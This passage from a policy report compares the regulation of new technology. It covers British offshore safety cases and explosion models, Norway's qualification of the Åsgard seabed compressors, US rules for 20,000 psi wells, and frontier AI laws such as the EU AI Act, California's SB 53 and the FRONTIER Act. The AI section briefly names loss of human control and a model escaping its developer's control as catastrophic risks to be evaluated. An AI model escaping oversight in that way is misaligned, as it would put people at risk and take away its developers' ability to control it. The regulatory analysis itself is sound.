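HSE argues in its defence that a safety case is never final. It records the best available argument, and the operator must revise it when the evidence changes. HSE's actions support this defence to a fair degree. It helped pay for the research that undermined its decisions, sent the early results to the whole industry and asked for a review within weeks. The ministry that released the Chinook Mk2 had done much less to produce the evidence it lacked.

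HSE also had no obvious alternative in November 1995. Refusing every safety case with a doubtful explosion model would have closed a large part of the British North Sea until somebody finished the tests. Like the Mk2, the platforms were already in use, and the country depended on them.

But acceptance gave people the impression that somebody had settled the question. *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, by HSE official Baily (1996), reports that more than 70% of workers surveyed for HSE felt more confident about their safety now that each installation had to have an accepted case. Their confidence was partly justified, since operators had made many improvements, but less so about the strength of blast walls, which HSE's own 1992 report had warned about.

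HSE's assessment of safety cases had similarly mixed results. HSE refused none of the 225 cases, but it asked for changes before accepting cases, and one drilling rig's owner withdrew its case and stopped offering the rig in Britain after failing to show that the risks were tolerable. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) examined how operators had answered its formal queries on a sample of cases. About 10% of the queries led to tangible safety improvements, while the rest produced clearer arguments or more information.

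The same evaluation estimated that the improvements in 13 safety cases would cut expected deaths by about 70%, from 4 to 1.19 a year. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. All these figures came from the operators' own risk calculations. HSE acknowledged that the figures were uncertain but argued that many of the errors would cancel out, since the same methods produced the before and after figures.

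Only some errors cancel out when the two figures are compared. If an operator has counted twice as many leaks as occur, both figures are twice as high as they should be, but the percentage is still right. But suppose the operator installs a wall that can withstand 0.5 bar because its model predicts explosion pressures of at most 0.5 bar. The model will then calculate that the wall stops every explosion. If the real pressure can reach 4.8 bar, the wall may stop only the weak ones, and most of the calculated improvement would not be real. The 70% estimate predates the test results, so it may well include errors of this kind, though nobody has published how large they were. Other improvements, such as moving people away from the hazard, would have helped even if the model was wrong.

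HSE's survey found that some of the industry's managers had doubts about risk calculations even before the tests, although most thought them useful for ranking risks. Graham Dalzell of BP was blunter at the workshop that Bucknell and colleagues recorded, saying that operators had concentrated too much on calculating numbers and too little on basic integrity and competence. He suggested they should have written a "Dangerousness Case", spelling out what could happen and what it would be like. Haddon-Cave made almost the same suggestion seven years later, after the Nimrod inquiry.

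HSE could have been more open about the gap without closing any platforms. Baily reports that HSE accepted many safety cases on the promise of improvements, which sometimes included better analysis as well as new hardware. It could have used the same arrangement to list the explosion model as an open question in every case that depended on one, with a review date. The crew and the operator's managers would then have known which part of the argument was provisional. Baily warned against treating acceptance as the end of a project, because the consultants who had written much of the case tended to leave after it was accepted.

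### The rules since then

In April 2006, new safety case regulations replaced those of 1992 and ended routine resubmission every three years. An operator must instead review its case thoroughly at least every five years and revise it whenever necessary. HSE now has the power it lacked in 1996: it can direct an operator to revise a case and can suspend one that is no longer adequate.

Another set of regulations, made in 2015, now covers most British offshore installations. It implemented a European directive that followed the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, in which a blowout in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill. The 2015 regulations kept the accepted safety case and the five-year review, and extended the safety case to cover major environmental damage from an accident.

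Operators still have to reassess old platforms as the evidence changes. HSE's *Structural strengthening of offshore topsides structures* lists new explosion data among the reasons for reassessment, along with age, since many platforms have outlived their intended lifespan. The models have improved, but in guidance that draws on research up to 2004, HSE complained that some developers did not disclose how they had validated their programs and that companies calculated the likelihood of different pressures inconsistently. Explosions also remain difficult to model. Hisken (2025) reports that obstacles as thin as one millimetre may significantly speed up a flame, while a risk analysis may have to cover distances of several hundred metres.

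## Qualifying new subsea and high-pressure offshore equipment

HSE accepted safety cases first and got full-scale explosion data afterwards. For new offshore equipment, Norway and the United States try to get the evidence before the equipment goes into service. Operators produce it through technology qualification, which is planned analysis and testing that shows the equipment will work within stated limits. Norway lets operators plan this process and audits how they carry it out. The United States approves projects in stages and has an independent engineer check the most critical equipment.

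### Norway's section 9

Havtil's *§ 9 Qualification and use of new technology and new methods*, part of Norway's Facilities Regulations, requires operators to draw up criteria for developing, testing and using new technology so that it meets health, safety and environmental requirements. The criteria must represent the actual conditions of use, and the technology must be adapted to solutions that are already accepted. The qualification must then demonstrate that the technology can meet the requirements. Havtil, the Norwegian offshore safety regulator, was known until 2024 as Petroleumstilsynet or, in English, the Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA).

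A known product counts as new technology if the operator uses it in a new way. A pump that has run for 20 years in a refinery is therefore new when it goes on the seabed. The buyers of the Mk3 Chinook had assumed that familiar displays would not count as new in an unfamiliar cockpit. The rule also applies to analysis tools, so it would arguably cover an explosion model used on a module much larger than any its developers had tested it on.

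The section does not set a test length or an acceptable failure rate. Havtil's guidance refers operators to a recommended practice, DNV-RP-A203, which they can use to work these out. The practice is a means of compliance for the qualification process, not for any particular machine. It lets a regulator that has never seen a seabed compressor specify how to decide what to test, even though the regulator cannot say in advance what would prove one safe. Norway has since put almost the same wording into its safety rules for carbon dioxide storage, in Havtil's *§ 14a Qualification and use of new technology and new methods*.

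### DNV's method, step by step

DNV is a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. One of the method's designers told Teknisk Ukeblad, a Norwegian engineering magazine, that DNV needed it because conventional certification assumes familiar technology and standards cover an innovation only partly. To choose the right tests, engineers first have to find out how the product could fail. The current edition, DNV (2019), aims to make every test traceable to a failure mode, and every failure mode to something the equipment has to do.

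DNV GL's (now DNV's) *Additive manufacturing* (2017), a guideline on 3D-printed parts, describes the six steps. The valve in the example below is imaginary, but most of the ways it could fail come from the guideline.

1. **Qualification basis.** The developer defines the technology, its functions, its surroundings and its targets. The valve must hold gas at 300 bar for 20 years in cold seawater.
2. **Technology assessment.** The developer divides the technology into parts and rates how new each one is. The printed metal body is new, while the seals are a standard type.
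3. **Threat assessment.** For each new part, the developer lists the ways it could fail and estimates how likely and how serious each would be. Printed metal may contain pores, corrode locally or vary in strength from one print run to the next.
4. **Qualification plan.** The developer chooses an activity to address each risk and says beforehand what result will count as a pass. It might cut up valve bodies from five print runs and require the weakest sample to be 20% stronger than necessary.
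5. **Execution.** The developer carries out the tests and calculations and records the results.
6. **Performance assessment.** The developer compares the results with the qualification basis, then approves the valve, redesigns it or gives up.

The developer can repeat steps. If samples from one print run are weak, the developer may change the printing process and return to the threat assessment, or lower the rated pressure in the qualification basis. Lowering the rating is legitimate as long as the valve is not later used at 300 bar, because DNV GL says that a successful qualification proves the claim only "for the cases covered".

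A certifying body can issue a statement of feasibility after the threat assessment, an endorsement of the plan, and a certificate at the end. An independent party can therefore object to a weak test before anybody has paid for it. However, the method does not require an independent party, and DNV GL says only that third parties "may be involved".

### How the novelty table directs the work

The second step rates each part from 1 to 4 using a table. The columns show how well proven the technology is, and the rows show how much experience people have with the intended application.

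| Application | Proven technology | Limited field history | New or unproven technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Limited knowledge | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| New | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Parts in category 1 go through ordinary design and quality control, while those in categories 2 to 4 continue to the threat assessment. If a machine has 200 parts and 180 are in category 1, the qualification team can concentrate on the other 20. DNV GL puts 3D-printed pressure equipment in category 3 or 4.

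The table makes it harder to argue from similarity alone, because a proven product in a new application scores 3, the same as an unproven product in a familiar one. But the saving depends on accurate ratings, since a part wrongly placed in category 1 gets no special tests. Two proven parts can also interfere with each other, so DNV GL's *Qualification of New Technology* (2012) states that proven parts in a novel arrangement may count as new technology. For the same reason, the 2017 guideline recommends at least a simplified assessment of every subsystem, however familiar.

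### A gas compressor on the seabed

The Åsgard field lies in the Norwegian Sea, about 200 km from land. Gas from two of its outlying reservoirs, Midgard and Mikkel, flows through long pipelines to a floating platform. As the pressure in the reservoirs falls, the gas slows, liquid collects in the pipes and the flow becomes unstable. A compressor can restore the pressure and works best close to the wells. The platform had no room for one, so it had to go either on a new platform or on the seabed.

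The operator, Statoil (now Equinor), chose the seabed and planned two parallel compressor trains in about 270 metres of water. In each train, a scrubber separates liquid from the gas, a pump moves the liquid, and an 11.5-megawatt compressor pushes the gas along. *Utbygging og drift av Åsgard undervannskompresjon* (Olje- og energidepartementet, 2011), the oil and energy ministry's proposal to parliament, notes that such advanced rotating machinery had previously run only on platforms and on land. Equinor (2012) said the project would mostly be "the first user of technology never before applied under comparable conditions".

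*Extended subsea compressor qualification program proves worth at Asgard* (Kleyhans and de Rougemont, 2016) reports that the compressor's manufacturer, MAN Diesel & Turbo, already had more than 100 machines of the type in gas transport and storage. The motor sits in the same sealed casing as the compressor, where the gas flows around it and cools it. On land, that gas is clean and dry, but gas from a well carries water, sand and chemicals. Whatever gets past the scrubber reaches the motor's insulation and bearings.

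The ratings below apply DNV's table to these descriptions as an illustration and are not Statoil's own. MAN tracked its progress on a different scale, the American Petroleum Institute's technology readiness levels.

| Part | Technology | Application | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary seabed pipe | Proven | Known | 1 |
| Speed control for a motor some 40 km away | Proven | Limited knowledge | 2 |
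| Land compressor running on gas from a well | Proven | New | 3 |
| Larger version of that compressor on the seabed | New | New | 4 |

### What Statoil tested on land

Component qualification began in 2005. According to *Statoil operating Gullfaks, Asgard subsea compression systems* (Ramberg and Davies, 2016), Statoil tested nearly 50 components and systems, including coolers, pumps, transformers, cables and controls. *Subsea Developments in Statoil* (Johansen, 2017) lists the failure mechanisms that worried the compressor team, including corrosion, erosion by sand and droplets, vibration, overheating and damage to electrical insulation.

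The main tests took place at K-lab, a Statoil test site beside a gas plant on the Norwegian coast, which could supply real gas at realistic pressures and flow rates. In 2008 MAN installed an 8-megawatt prototype there, the largest available at the time. By late 2009 it had run for 3,250 hours on wet gas and been available more than 98% of the time. Offshore Engineer's *MAN to put pressure on Asgard* describes an endurance run of more than 3,000 hours, followed by 2,500 hours on gas containing 1% to 5% liquid by weight.

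These hours are very weak statistical evidence. By the formula given earlier, 3,250 hours without a failure would support a claim of less than one failure in about 1,080 hours, or 45 days. Statoil wanted the subsea plant to be available about 96% of the time. It expected to need five days to respond to a breakdown and ten to replace a module, so the target allowed roughly one such breakdown a year. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would require running one machine for three years without a failure.

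The tests were more useful for studying particular kinds of damage. Suppose that engineers open a compressor after 3,250 hours and find that droplets have worn away 0.1 mm of a blade that can safely lose 2 mm. If the wear continues at the same rate, the blade will last 65,000 hours, or more than seven years. The engineers can estimate this after four and a half months because they know which damage to measure and have reason to think it progresses steadily. Measuring wear would not reveal a fault in the control software.

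The seabed machine would be almost 50% more powerful than the prototype, so MAN still had to verify a larger motor. It also had to qualify the metal seals, the connectors that carry electricity through the casing, and the control of the magnetic bearings, which hold the spinning shaft in place without touching it. Staff at K-lab tested the motor with a simulator that imitated a very long cable. Statoil then dug a shallow pit at K-lab, filled it with water and, in 2014, ran a complete compressor module in it. The same year, engineers at a yard in Egersund tested whether the modules worked together.

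The pit tests were done under water but not at a depth of 270 metres, and nobody could reproduce 15 years on the seabed. Statoil kept a complete spare train on shore in case of unexpected problems. According to Ramberg and Davies, a specially modified ship could typically replace a failed module in two to three weeks. The project cost just over 19 billion kroner, according to Equinor (2015).

### What the regulator checked

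The oil and energy ministry reports that the regulator, Petroleumstilsynet, followed the technology for several years through meetings with Statoil and asked for written explanations when it reviewed the development plan. It did not certify the compressor or approve each test. It found nothing to indicate that Statoil could not develop the plant in line with the rules, and recommended approval without special conditions. This modest finding was reasonable because the compressor did not yet exist.

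Petroleumstilsynet (PSA) audited the project while Statoil was building the plant. The first audit, in October 2013, covered nine topics, including the management of uncertainty and the qualification of new technology, and found nothing to criticise, according to Offshore Energy's *PSA Conducts Audit of Subsea Compression at Åsgard* (2013). The next audit report, Petroleumstilsynet's *Tilsynsrapport prosjektoppfølging av Åsgard subseakompresjon 18.2.2014* (2014), also found no breaches. It records that Statoil had tested every component separately but not yet the whole system, and that detailed design had turned up new elements that needed qualification and that nobody had identified earlier. A novelty rating done only at the start would have missed these elements.

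In May 2015, a few months before the plant started up, Petroleumstilsynet audited the spare modules, which had to be ready to replace a failed one at short notice (*Tilsynsrapport etter tilsyn med Åsgard undervannskompresjons prosjektet hos Vestbase i Kristiansund*, 2015). Statoil had studied how the equipment might fail on the seabed but had paid less attention to how it might fail in storage. It could not explain how it would notice a fault developing in a stored module. It had thought of covering the cables against sunlight, but could not show that it had looked systematically for other kinds of damage.

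The inspectors also asked for the barrier strategy, the plan for the layers of protection against an accident. Statoil could not produce it, although the inspectors had already asked for it in November 2014. The missing strategy is arguably a more serious safety gap than any shortage of test hours. Petroleumstilsynet classed the maintenance problem as a point for improvement and listed the missing strategy under other comments, so neither counted as a breach.

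### Ten years of service

The first train started up in September 2015 and the second in early 2016. Johansen reports that the station was available more than 99% of the time in its first two years, and that most stoppages happened because the platform supplying it lost power. The compressors, which had received the most attention, kept running. The worst failure was in a pump, which seized on 18 July 2017. The ship's crew replaced it, and the train restarted 24 days after the breakdown.

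The two machines had run for 80,000 hours after five years, according to the manufacturer in Oilfield Technology's *World's first subsea compression system completes five years in operation*. Equinor's *New technology increases gas recovery on Åsgard* (2025) reports almost 100% uptime over ten years. Equinor replaced the compressor modules with a newly qualified generation, one in 2023 and the other in 2025. Petroleumstilsynet's *Samtykke gis til å ta i bruk oppgradert undervannskompresjonsanlegg på Åsgard* (2023) shows that the regulator approved the use of the upgraded plant two months after Equinor applied, partly on the basis of the documents Equinor submitted.

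All these performance figures come from companies with an interest in the technology, but Equinor probably would not have bought a second generation of the machine if the first had kept breaking down. The figures are much better evidence of reliability than of safety, because a plant can run 99% of the time and still have an unacceptable chance of a major gas leak. Even if no such leak occurred in the 80,000 hours, they would support only a claim of less than one leak in about 27,000 hours, or three years of running for one machine.

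Statoil's other seabed compression station, at the Gullfaks field, had more trouble early on than Åsgard's. It went into service a month later under the same rule. Gjerde's *In the driving seat for subsea compression* reports that a leak in the umbilical, the 16-kilometre cable from the platform, led Statoil to retrieve both compressors in May 2016. The station did not run again until June 2017. The cable carried power, signals and chemicals inside one sleeve, and the incident caused a chemical spill, according to the regulator, the PSA.

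The Gullfaks compressor had been through years of qualification, but the problem was in the power umbilical, the cable that fed it. Ramberg and Davies mention that a system test in 2014 used a simulator in place of the umbilical. A simulator is a sensible way to test the electrical supply, but it cannot reveal a leak. The umbilical may well have been tested separately. But long umbilicals were already common offshore, and parts listed as familiar in a novelty table tend to go through ordinary quality control.

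### Wells above 15,000 psi

In the Gulf of Mexico, oil companies had found reservoirs whose pressure exceeded the usual limit for subsea equipment, 15,000 pounds per square inch (psi), or about 1,000 times atmospheric pressure. The next step was equipment for 20,000 psi. Making everything a third thicker would not be enough, because the stress in a thick pipe is concentrated at its inner surface. If the outer radius is $k$ times the inner radius and the pressure inside is $p$, the stress around the inner surface is

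$$\sigma = p\,\frac{k^2+1}{k^2-1}.$$

A pipe with $k = 2$ that holds 15,000 psi has a stress of 25,000 psi at its inner surface. To keep the same stress at 20,000 psi, $k$ has to rise to 3. The wall becomes twice as thick and contains about 2.7 times as much steel, for a pressure only a third higher. Thick steel is also harder to make uniformly strong, and the designer has to consider whether small cracks will grow each time the pressure rises and falls. (The formula ignores the pressure of the sea outside, which helps a little.)

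The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the American offshore safety regulator, applies special rules to wells that need equipment rated above 15,000 psi or 350°F (177°C). Before 2024, its regulations had no detailed standard for such equipment. Although many of BSEE's rules were prescriptive, its requirement for safety valves inside the well was goal-based. The operator had to describe its design analysis and tests, and explain why these ensured that the valves were fit for service.

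BSEE controlled the project through a series of approvals. An operator needed approval of a conceptual plan before completing a production well or installing the subsea tree, the set of valves on top of the well. It needed approval of a fuller deepwater operations plan before starting production, and it also needed separate permits for work on each well. A problem with the basic concept could therefore come up before the operator had built everything around it.

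In guidance issued in 2019, BSEE also asked for reports from an independent third party, typically an engineering firm or a classification society such as DNV. The operator nominates the reviewer, and BSEE decides whether to accept the nomination. The reviewer examines the design, the choice of materials, the calculations and the tests. A manufacturer can also have its equipment reviewed before any particular field needs it. An operator that later wants to use the equipment has to show that conditions in its well are within the limits the review covered.

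### Anchor and the 2024 rule

Anchor, about 225 km off Louisiana, was the first deepwater project to produce oil with 20,000 psi technology. Its operator, Chevron, committed to the $5.7 billion project in December 2019 and announced first oil on 12 August 2024. The wells reach reservoirs about 10 km below sea level. Chevron needed other new equipment as well as subsea trees, because the weakest part of a well limits the pressure it can withstand. The drillship Deepwater Titan, for example, had to carry 20,000 psi blowout preventers, the large valves that seal a well in an emergency.

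BSEE published a new rule on high-pressure wells on 30 August 2024, less than three weeks after Chevron's announcement, and it took effect on 29 October. Much of it made existing guidance and practice binding. An operator that wants to use new or unusual technology has to submit a conceptual plan, and independent reviewers have to examine new equipment that acts as a barrier against a blowout. "New or unusual" covers equipment that is new to the region or to the expected conditions. Like DNV's table, the definition therefore considers the application as well as the technology.

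Chevron won approval for Anchor under the older regulations and the guidance, and the detailed rule came afterwards, just as NATO's airworthiness code came after the first orders for large uncrewed aircraft. Unlike the buyers of those aircraft, Chevron knew from the start that it would have to produce design evidence and show it to an outsider, so it could make that evidence a condition of buying the equipment. A second 20,000 psi project, Shenandoah, started production in July 2025. Neither field has been producing long enough to show much about how the equipment ages.

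### Who decides what to test

Under section 9, the company that wants to use the equipment writes the criteria, plans the tests and judges the results. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Recommended practice for Qualification of new technology and barrier elements* (2022), which is for companies without a procedure of their own, tells the operator to make a business case before it assesses the technology. It suggests checking in with the regulator around the stage of large-scale prototype tests. By then the operator may have spent a lot of money and be reluctant to hear that it has overlooked something.

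At Åsgard this arrangement worked well for reliability. Statoil and its partners would lose production whenever the compressors stopped, so nobody had to force them to test the bearings. The incentive is weaker for a rare accident that will probably not happen during any manager's time in the job, and the missing barrier strategy is consistent with that. The American requirement for an outside reviewer makes most sense for equipment whose failure could cause such an accident, since a blowout can kill people and pollute a coast but is too rare to affect ordinary production figures. The reviewer still depends on the operator for work, as assessors do on European railways, and sees mainly the evidence the operator and manufacturer have produced.

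Stated limits also matter once a project is a commercial success. Johansen's slides report as good news that Åsgard had been "producing above design rates since start-up". The compressors may have had ample margin for this, but a qualification covers only the conditions in its basis. Whenever an operator exceeds a design figure, somebody has to check whether the old evidence still applies.

A DNV GL researcher told Marine Technology News that as subsea systems combine more functions, failures in how the parts work together become harder to identify. Åsgard's engineers could list most of the ways their compressor might fail because corrosion, erosion and damaged insulation were familiar from other machines, even if nobody had encountered them together on the seabed. DNV's method turns the list of failures from the threat assessment into tests. If people do not yet understand how a technology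 fails, the list will have gaps, and the qualification plan will not include tests for the missing failures.

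## What frontier AI rules require developers to show

A qualification plan can test only for failures that someone has thought of, and for frontier AI that list is far from complete. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and laws usually define it by the computing power used to train them. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws without waiting for a complete list, and several bills are pending in the US Congress.

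These rules place duties of very different strength on developers:

- A duty to disclose: the developer publishes or reports what it does about serious risks.
- A duty to follow its own framework: the developer writes a safety policy and has to keep to it.
- A duty to show adequate safety: the developer has to satisfy somebody that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Suppose a company's framework requires one round of tests before each release to check whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. If the company hides a bad result, it breaches a duty to disclose. If it skips the tests, it breaches a duty to follow its framework. But if one round of tests is too little, the company has breached neither duty. Only a duty to show adequate safety, the kind a safety case is meant to fulfil, would require it to do more.

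| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Strongest duty | Does release have to wait for approval? | Who judges adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Assess and mitigate risk | No | The developer, then the European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Follow own framework | No | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Introduced, since revised | Undergo assessment of adequacy | No | A licensed private verifier |
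| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Meet government standards | Government tests come first | Government evaluators |
| MONITOR Act | Just introduced | Get a model approved | Yes | A new regulator, using private verifiers |

### Europe's duty to assess and mitigate

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that point, or of learning that the model will reach it. Since 2 August 2025 the developer has also had to:

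- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them
- protect the model and its infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The Act's duty to mitigate sets a goal but does not specify how far the developer must reduce a risk. The Act also calls for standardised evaluation methods without naming any.

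Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until Europe has harmonised standards, the official technical standards that carry a presumption of compliance. A developer that does not sign has to show the Commission that it has an adequate alternative. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The arrangement closely resembles the acceptable means of compliance in British military aviation, except that the regulator adopted the Code before anyone had years of experience with it.

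Under the safety and security chapter, the developer works through these steps:

1. It writes a framework that defines tiers of risk in advance, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and decides which tiers it would accept.
2. It evaluates the model for at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control.
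3. It compares the results with its own criteria, leaving a safety margin for what the tests may have missed, and goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable.
4. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release.

The developer therefore sets the standard the model must meet and is the first to judge whether it does. The AI Office can disagree, but the developer does not have to wait for its opinion before releasing the model.

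The chapter also calls for independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. The first is for a model at least as safe as one that has already been through the whole process, provided the developer knows enough about the older model to make the comparison. This works much like the reference systems in European rail rules. The second is for a developer that has searched properly and found nobody qualified, which must then count the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

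The Commission could not enforce any of this for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer for failing to carry out a required evaluation without showing that the model is dangerous, but to demand extra safeguards, its own evaluation must first raise a serious and substantiated concern.

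### The European rules that had to wait

The same Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, and Europe treated the lack of methods for these systems quite differently. The rules cover uses such as screening job applicants, scoring credit and marking exams, as well as AI safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices. Before selling a system, the provider has to show that it meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality and human oversight. These requirements are goals, and harmonised standards were supposed to turn them into something a company could check.

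The European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting the high-risk rules only after it had confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, with a latest start date for each group of rules. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. The rules for listed uses such as recruitment moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The duties will begin on those dates even if the standards are late again.

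Europe delayed its rules for high-risk systems such as recruitment software but kept those for the most powerful models, even though these models are harder to evaluate. One reason is that providers cannot sell a high-risk system without showing compliance, so missing standards could have kept harmless products off the market. A frontier developer, by contrast, can release its model on its own judgement and argue with the Commission afterwards. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, and each can afford a team to work out what a vague duty means, whereas a small firm that sells exam-marking software needs something closer to a checklist.

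### Disclosure in California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Every developer of a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations must publish a report when it releases a new one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and decide whether to release a model. Developers must report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days.

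No official decides whether the framework is good enough. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but a company whose framework promises little has few commitments it could break. The company can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The duty to follow the framework still matters because it lets a court enforce what would otherwise be a voluntary promise.

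New York nearly imposed a duty of adequate safety. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though it left the courts to decide what "unreasonable" meant. The governor then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, places Illinois in the same group, with a law built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

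### The FRONTIER Act and its tiers

The most detailed American attempt to impose a duty of adequate safety is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised it, but the July text shows most clearly how a legislature might write a safety duty that nobody yet knows how to meet.

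The bill places heavier duties on larger developers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations | Publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a framework, have an annual audit |
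| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Retain a licensed verifier |

An auditor checks whether the company did what its framework promised. A verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, checks whether the framework, the company's management and its safeguards are good enough. The verifier's remit includes models that the company uses only internally.

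A developer can release a model without waiting for either of them. It publishes its report before or at the same time as the release, and the verifier reports on the company as a whole at least every six months. A large developer must register to operate a frontier model, but registration requires only a form and a fee.

The FRONTIER Act leaves the minimum contents of a framework to regulations, which a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to write. The Act lists subjects the regulations must address, such as how the developer sets risk thresholds, tests against them and decides whether to release, but it does not set any thresholds itself. The Civil Aviation Authority needed almost six years to agree a method for modems, so regulations written in six months may do little more than repeat the list of subjects. The Under Secretary would have to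 review the regulations every year, so later versions could be more specific.

The bill's computing power threshold may contain a drafting mistake. The Under Secretary is supposed to set the threshold so that it captures dangerous models, taking account of more efficient training methods, but has the power only to raise it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover them.

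### When benefits outweigh catastrophic risk

The verifier must judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a weapon, an attack carried out without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the developer's control.

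The simplest way to read the test is as a comparison of expected values. If a model brings benefits worth $B$ a year, and there is a probability $p$ each year that it causes a catastrophe costing $H$, it passes when

$$B > pH, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{B}{H}.$$

A hypothetical model with benefits of $50 billion a year and a possible catastrophe costing $500 billion would pass the benefits test if the annual chance of the catastrophe were below 10%. If a verifier put that chance at 1%, the expected harm would be $5 billion a year, and a $10 million safeguard that halved the chance would prevent $2.5 billion of it. ALARP would require the developer to install the safeguard because it costs so much less than the harm it would prevent. The model would pass the benefits test without it.

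The test also sets no upper limit on risk. The more useful a model is, the more risk the bill allows, even if the people who benefit are not those who would be hurt. If the same model brought benefits of $250 billion, it would pass with an annual chance of catastrophe just under 50%. Under a British-style limit on tolerable risk, it could fail however useful it was.

The test has some merit because it makes the verifier consider what society loses if a useful model stays off the market, and it does not require anyone to prove that a catastrophe is impossible. But it needs a value for $p$, and for a type of catastrophe that has never happened, careful people could disagree by a factor of a hundred or more. If $p$ is 0.1%, the imaginary model's expected harm is $0.5 billion and it passes easily, but if $p$ is 20%, the expected harm is $100 billion and it fails badly. Offshore risk assessments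 were similarly sensitive to the choice of explosion model, although operators had records of gas leaks.

### A duty that waits for a verifier

The FRONTIER Act leaves the method of verification to the verifiers, who in effect propose a means of compliance for the government to approve. To get a licence, an organisation submits a plan setting out the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use and how it would keep them up to date. Before granting the licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses reach the acceptable level.

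That finding is demanding because, if nobody knows how to estimate the chance of catastrophe, no applicant can honestly claim that its method keeps that chance acceptably low. The Under Secretary would then have to refuse every application or approve methods that fall short of what the bill describes.

Refusing a licence can delay the duty of very large developers to retain a verifier, because that duty begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses a verifier with capacity to take on the work. If the licensing rules took the full 180 days and the first licence followed at once, the duty would begin about 18 months after the bill became law, and the first six-monthly report might arrive at 24 months. If the first licence took another year, the duty would begin at 30 months. If nobody qualified, the duty would never begin, and the bill has no fallback for that case, though Congress's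 auditors would have to report every year on the number of licensed verifiers and their capacity.

Once the duty applies, a verifier gets access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to say how it will respond to any recommended corrections, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. The developer pays for the work, as railway proposers usually pay their assessors, but the government licenses the verifier. The verifier can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to fall short, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction, so it has a strong reason to write down its doubts. But it is immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of wilful misconduct.

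The bill does little to make a company act on a bad report. Suppose a verifier finds a company's safeguards against biological misuse inadequate and recommends delaying a new feature. The company replies on time that it will improve the safeguards next year, and the verifier calls that response inadequate. The company has still complied with every duty that carries a penalty. It can be fined for failing to retain a verifier, grant access or file its responses, but the text contains no explicit duty to make the corrections or reach the acceptable level. The regulations might add one, since they must address "circumstances mandating corrective action", though that phrase appears among the rules for verifiers. Otherwise, the pressure on the company comes from publicity, further assessments that the Under Secretary can order, and the government's emergency powers.

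### Emergency orders and the burden of proof

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that finds such a risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the company receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. It then has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. A federal court in Washington can overturn a final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Breaking an order can cost $10 million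 a day, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

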